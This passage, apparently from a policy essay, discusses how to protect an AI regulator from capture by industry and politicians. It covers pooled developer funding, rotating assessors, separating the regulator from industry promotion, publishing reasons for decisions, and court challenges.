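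Because the researchers made these changes together, the results do not show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may be hard to copy in AI. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent assessors might disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and no reading could prove either of them wrong. The payment is much easier to copy. If five frontier developers each put $20 million a year into a common fund, it would raise $100 million a year, more than six times the current budget of the government's testing centre. Anthropic takes in $20 million in revenue about every two hours. Newcomers could pay less, which would also lower the toll in Khan's tollbooth comparison.

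Rotating assessors helps for similar reasons. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to step down after five years, though the audit firm may stay. In AI, a regulator might struggle to find enough qualified replacements, and each new team would need months to learn a developer's systems. Replacing part of the team every year would lose less knowledge than replacing all of it at once.

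A legislature can also separate the regulator from the department that promotes the industry. This counters the conflict of interest that led to the abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but it does not stop politicians from intervening. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the agencies Congress created to replace the AEC.

Publishing a regulator's reasons helps protect it from influence by both companies and politicians. If it has to explain why it approved one developer's training run and refused another's, competitors and journalists can look for favouritism. Khan argues that a regulator that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company, so it should have to consult the public and justify each change. These steps take time, so the regulator would need a faster procedure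 for emergencies.

Funders could also publish their reasons for cancelling a grant, choose reviewers from outside the field and let another agency decide the risky cases. The July 2026 biology policy adopts these safeguards only in part, because the agency that wants to fund the work still makes the final decision.

Courts are the last protection, and they work better against a politician's reprisal than against quiet favours to a company. A developer that loses its licence or contract has a reason to sue. When a regulator is too lenient, the people at risk may not know, and in American courts they would have to show that the decision had harmed them or was about to. A law could assign someone, such as a public advocate with access to the regulator's files, to challenge lenient decisions.
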